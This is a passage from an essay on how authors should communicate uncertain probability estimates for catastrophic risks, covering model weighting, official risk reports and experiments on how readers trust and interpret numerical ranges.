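The same author could write two other sentences that are accurate but much less helpful. "Two of my three models put the risk at 5% or less" makes the third model sound like an outlier, although it contributes 6 of the 8.2 percentage points. "I cannot rule out a 30% risk" leaves out that the author gives 80% of the weight to much lower figures. Readers can't work out the 8% from either sentence.

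The figures in the table's last line come from Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to models under which the observed evidence was more likely. Suppose the author thinks the incident has a 10% chance of happening if the first model is right, 20% if the second is, and 60% if the third is.

| Model's result | Chance of the incident by 2030 | Weight now | Weight after the incident | Weight if there is none |
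|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 19% | 53% |
| 5% | 20% | 35% | 30% | 37% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 51% | 10% |
| Weighted mean | 23.5% | 8.2% | 17.0% | 5.5% |

For the third model, the new weight after an incident is 0.20 × 0.60, divided by the overall chance of the incident, 0.235, which gives 51%. (For simplicity, the incident changes only the weights and leaves each model's own result alone.)

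The last row also provides a check on the author's estimate. There is a 23.5% chance that it will move to 17.0% and a 76.5% chance that it will move to 5.5%, which gives a weighted average of 8.2%, the same as the present estimate. The two must match, because an author who expects the evidence to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already.

### Is 1% to 30% too wide to use?

The range needs a best estimate with it because a range this wide could justify any decision on its own. For the city that can spend $2 million to prevent a $30 million loss, the best estimate of 8.2% gives an expected loss of $2.46 million, so the city should spend the money.

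The range also helps officials estimate how much further research is worth, which they can't do from "about 8%" alone. If they could find out which model was right before deciding, they would pay for the precaution only if it was the 30% model. The city's average cost, in millions of dollars, would be 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.20 × 2, or 1.06. That is $940,000 less than paying now, so a study that settled the question in time would be worth up to that much. If the three models had given 7.9%, 8.2% and 8.5%, the overall figure would still be about 8%, but the study would be worth nothing because the city would pay for the precaution whatever the result.

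A worse problem is that authors can stretch a range to avoid blame. A range of "0% to 100%" can't be wrong, and someone nervous about a disaster could add a fourth model that gives 60% and publish "1% to 60%". Printing each model's weight makes this harder. If the new model gets 5% of the weight and the others shrink in proportion, the mean rises from 8.2% to 10.8%, and the author has to defend the higher figure. If the new model gets 0.1%, the mean hardly moves, but readers can see that the upper end comes from a model with almost no weight. A simple rule would be to let a model set an end of the range only if it has at least 5% of the weight, and to mention models with less in a note.

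Authors also face pressure to make ranges too narrow. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may respond better to guidance with a narrow range, and that they were more likely to rely on other people's estimates when the range was narrow. An author who narrows a range from 1–30% to 4–12% may therefore look more expert while telling readers less.

### How official reports do it

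The IPCC's climate reports use likelihood terms and a separate five-level scale for confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. The author with three models might write "very unlikely (about 8%), low confidence". Here "low confidence" would mean that the 8% could change a lot, as it does in the table above. Some readers could mistake it for doubt that the event is unlikely, or for a reason to ignore the estimate, so a plain sentence about the evidence is safer unless the report defines its terms.

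The IPCC's likelihood terms leave authors more room to understate or overstate a probability than they seem to. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares the IPCC's scale with those of the European Food Safety Authority and NATO. The food authority's "likely" covers 66% to 90%, while the IPCC's covers 66% to 100%. An IPCC author who believes 97% can therefore write "likely" and stay within the rules. An 8% risk can be "very unlikely" or just "unlikely", since those bands also overlap. Teigen also notes that IPCC reports often use "can" and "could", which aren't on the scale.

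The UK government published the latest edition of its list of serious national risks, the *National Risk Register 2026*, in July. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains that officials place each risk in one of five probability bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The top of each of the middle three bands is five times the bottom. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is in the 5% to 25% band.

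Each of these probabilities is for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, confirms that departments estimate the likelihood of that scenario, not of the hazard in general. Giving a probability for a described disaster is good practice because readers know what they are preparing for. But someone who reads 5% to 25% as the chance of any pandemic will underestimate that chance, which also includes milder pandemics. The register's method also leaves out the extremes that worry people who write about extinction.

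The band an estimate falls in depends on the period it covers. The register uses a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, but a two-year period for malicious acts such as cyber attacks. An attack with a 3% chance over two years is in the 1% to 5% band, but at the same rate its chance over five years would be 7.3%, which is in the 5% to 25% band. The three-model estimate of 8.2% by 2100 would also fall in the 5% to 25% band, but if the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance over the next five years would be only about 0.6%, two bands lower. The government avoids this problem for AI by classing it as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assessing it separately.

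*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent official assessment of AI, gives fewer numbers. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the range of outcomes more specific. Its summary says that AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, but gives no probability for any of these. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also cautions that experts' views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control.

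A group that size could hardly have agreed on one number, and an average would have hidden the disagreement. But a minister who reads "vary widely" can't tell whether the experts' estimates range from 0.001% to 1% or from 1% to 90%, and those ranges would call for very different policies. The group could have printed the lowest and highest serious estimates, and named the groups that gave them, without anyone having to agree.

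Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and proposes that experts divide their judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In his example, you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. The three parts for rolling a star are then 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The chance of a star is at least 1/6, and it could be as high as 4/6 if all the hidden sides have stars. You might estimate 1/3 from the sides you have seen.

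An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 25% could mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Lohn is right that these are very different reports. Asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side would reveal the difference and take little effort. But the three numbers are a poor replacement for a probability, because someone deciding whether to buy a precaution still needs one figure, and by Lohn's own arithmetic both reports give 25%. The second report would also let a headline writer choose between "0.1% certain" and "99.7% plausible", a far wider choice than 1% or 30%.

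### Do ranges cost an author trust?

Authors often leave out a range because they fear looking incompetent. Experiments suggest this fear is mostly misplaced. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects such as British unemployment, immigration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a central figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

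The next table gives the combined effects, compared with the central figure alone, in standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Central figure with a range | Central figure with a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

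The vague sentence reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as the range did. People's prior attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the immigration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested 1,531 readers of a live BBC News story on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% made the number seem slightly more uncertain but did not significantly affect trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

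All of these figures described the present or the past, and most of the ranges were narrow. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw "range between 10% and 34%". The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12.

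A second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in Britain, included a forecast, which is closer to what an author writing about catastrophe publishes. Participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and some were also given a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, but it also didn't make the forecast seem more uncertain. Some readers may have kept trusting the number because they didn't take in the range, in which case it didn't show them how uncertain the forecast was.

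Giving a range can increase trust. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (Stanford University, 2019) describes a study in which Lauren Howe and her colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise about four feet in the next century. When the prediction also included a range of one to seven feet, the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher than with the four-foot figure alone. Adding only the seven-foot worst case brought no such gain. An author who writes only "up to 30%" may therefore miss this benefit, because the low end of the range seems to help make the high end believable.

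The gain disappeared when the text gave both cases and then added that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. High trust was then 4.9 points lower than with the central figure alone. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, one of the researchers concludes that too much uncertainty backfires. Limiting it may help persuade readers, but an author who omits a known danger that no model covers, just to protect the other numbers, would be dishonestly understating the risk. It is better to name the danger and say whether it would raise or lower the estimate. Giesbrecht, in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, points out that the team didn't test messages that also give the probability of each case, as the three-model author does with weights.

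Neither van der Bles's team nor Kerr's found a case where a range raised trust. The subject may explain the difference, since people might expect honest scientists to be unsure about the sea a century from now but expect a government to know how many people are unemployed. People also react to ranges in opposite ways, which averages hide. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes a re-analysis of several studies in which 25% to 49% of participants thought ranges suggested honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% thought they suggested dishonesty and incompetence.

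### Which part of the range do readers remember?

A reader can trust a range and still misread it. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, and this made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed to participants. They noticed that there was a range, but apparently couldn't judge whether it was wide without something to compare it with. Readers may not realize how wide "1% to 30%" is, so it would help to add that the top figure is thirty times the bottom one.

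Some people also discard most of the range and keep one end. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to choose between two places to live. For the first place, two studies gave different estimates of the risk of a nerve disease. For the second, the risk was known, and a computer adjusted it until the participant found the two places equally attractive. When the estimates for the first place were 110 and 240 cases per million, a participant who averaged them would find the places equally attractive at a known risk of 175 per million.

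| Order of the two studies | Did participants learn which was newer? | People | Average answer | Settled on 240 | Settled on 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 191 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 170 | 1 | 4 |
| 110, then 240 | Yes, 240 | 94 | 197 | 23 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | Yes, 110 | 74 | 159 | 0 | 18 |

When the high figure came second, 22% of people adopted it outright, even though nobody had told them it was newer, compared with 3% when it came first. Once they knew the dates, about a quarter of each group relied on the newer study alone. Favoring the newer study can be reasonable, because newer studies are often better, but ignoring the older one completely is hard to justify.

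Most people gave sensible answers. The median stayed between 175 and 185 in all four groups, so a minority with extreme answers moved the averages.

The effects were also much weaker when the studies' figures were closer together, at 150 and 200, so they may be stronger for a range whose ends differ by a factor of 30.

When order isn't the cause, more people seem to favor the high end than the low end. Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, found that people put "inordinate weight" on the higher of two conflicting risk assessments, whether they came from government or industry. A wide range without a best estimate may therefore lead some readers to fear a risk well above the middle of the range. People in these experiments had only the conflicting assessments to use. A best estimate gives readers another figure, though some may still choose one end of the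 range.

*At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that readers also vary substantially in whether they think some values in a range are more likely than others. *Seeing What You Want to See* reported two later studies in which people's motives and worldviews influenced these judgments, even after the researchers allowed for skill with numbers. The influence weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. So the three-model author should follow the headline with a second sentence: "I give the 1% model 45% of the weight and the 30% model 20%." Without it, readers can assume that the truth is probably near 1% if they want reassurance, or near 30% if they are frightened.

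Experiments on weather forecasts give more reason for optimism, because they test what people do with the numbers. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, whose road-salting experiment appeared earlier, compared people who received numerical uncertainty estimates with people who didn't, rather than with a perfect reasoner. They concluded that specific numbers increased trust and gave people a better idea of what to expect. In the salting task, people who saw the probability of freezing also made better decisions. But those participants decided night after night and could learn from the results, which isn't possible with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

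Even a well-designed range may never reach the public. Van der Bles and colleagues describe numerical ranges as uncommon in news reporting, and newspapers abroad often repeated only one of Japan's two earthquake ranges. An author can prepare by assuming that an editor will keep only the first number. If the sentence begins "My models give figures from 1% to 30%", readers may see only the 1%. If it begins "I think there is about an 8% chance" and gives the event and date before the range, an editor can cut the range and readers will still get the author's best estimate.
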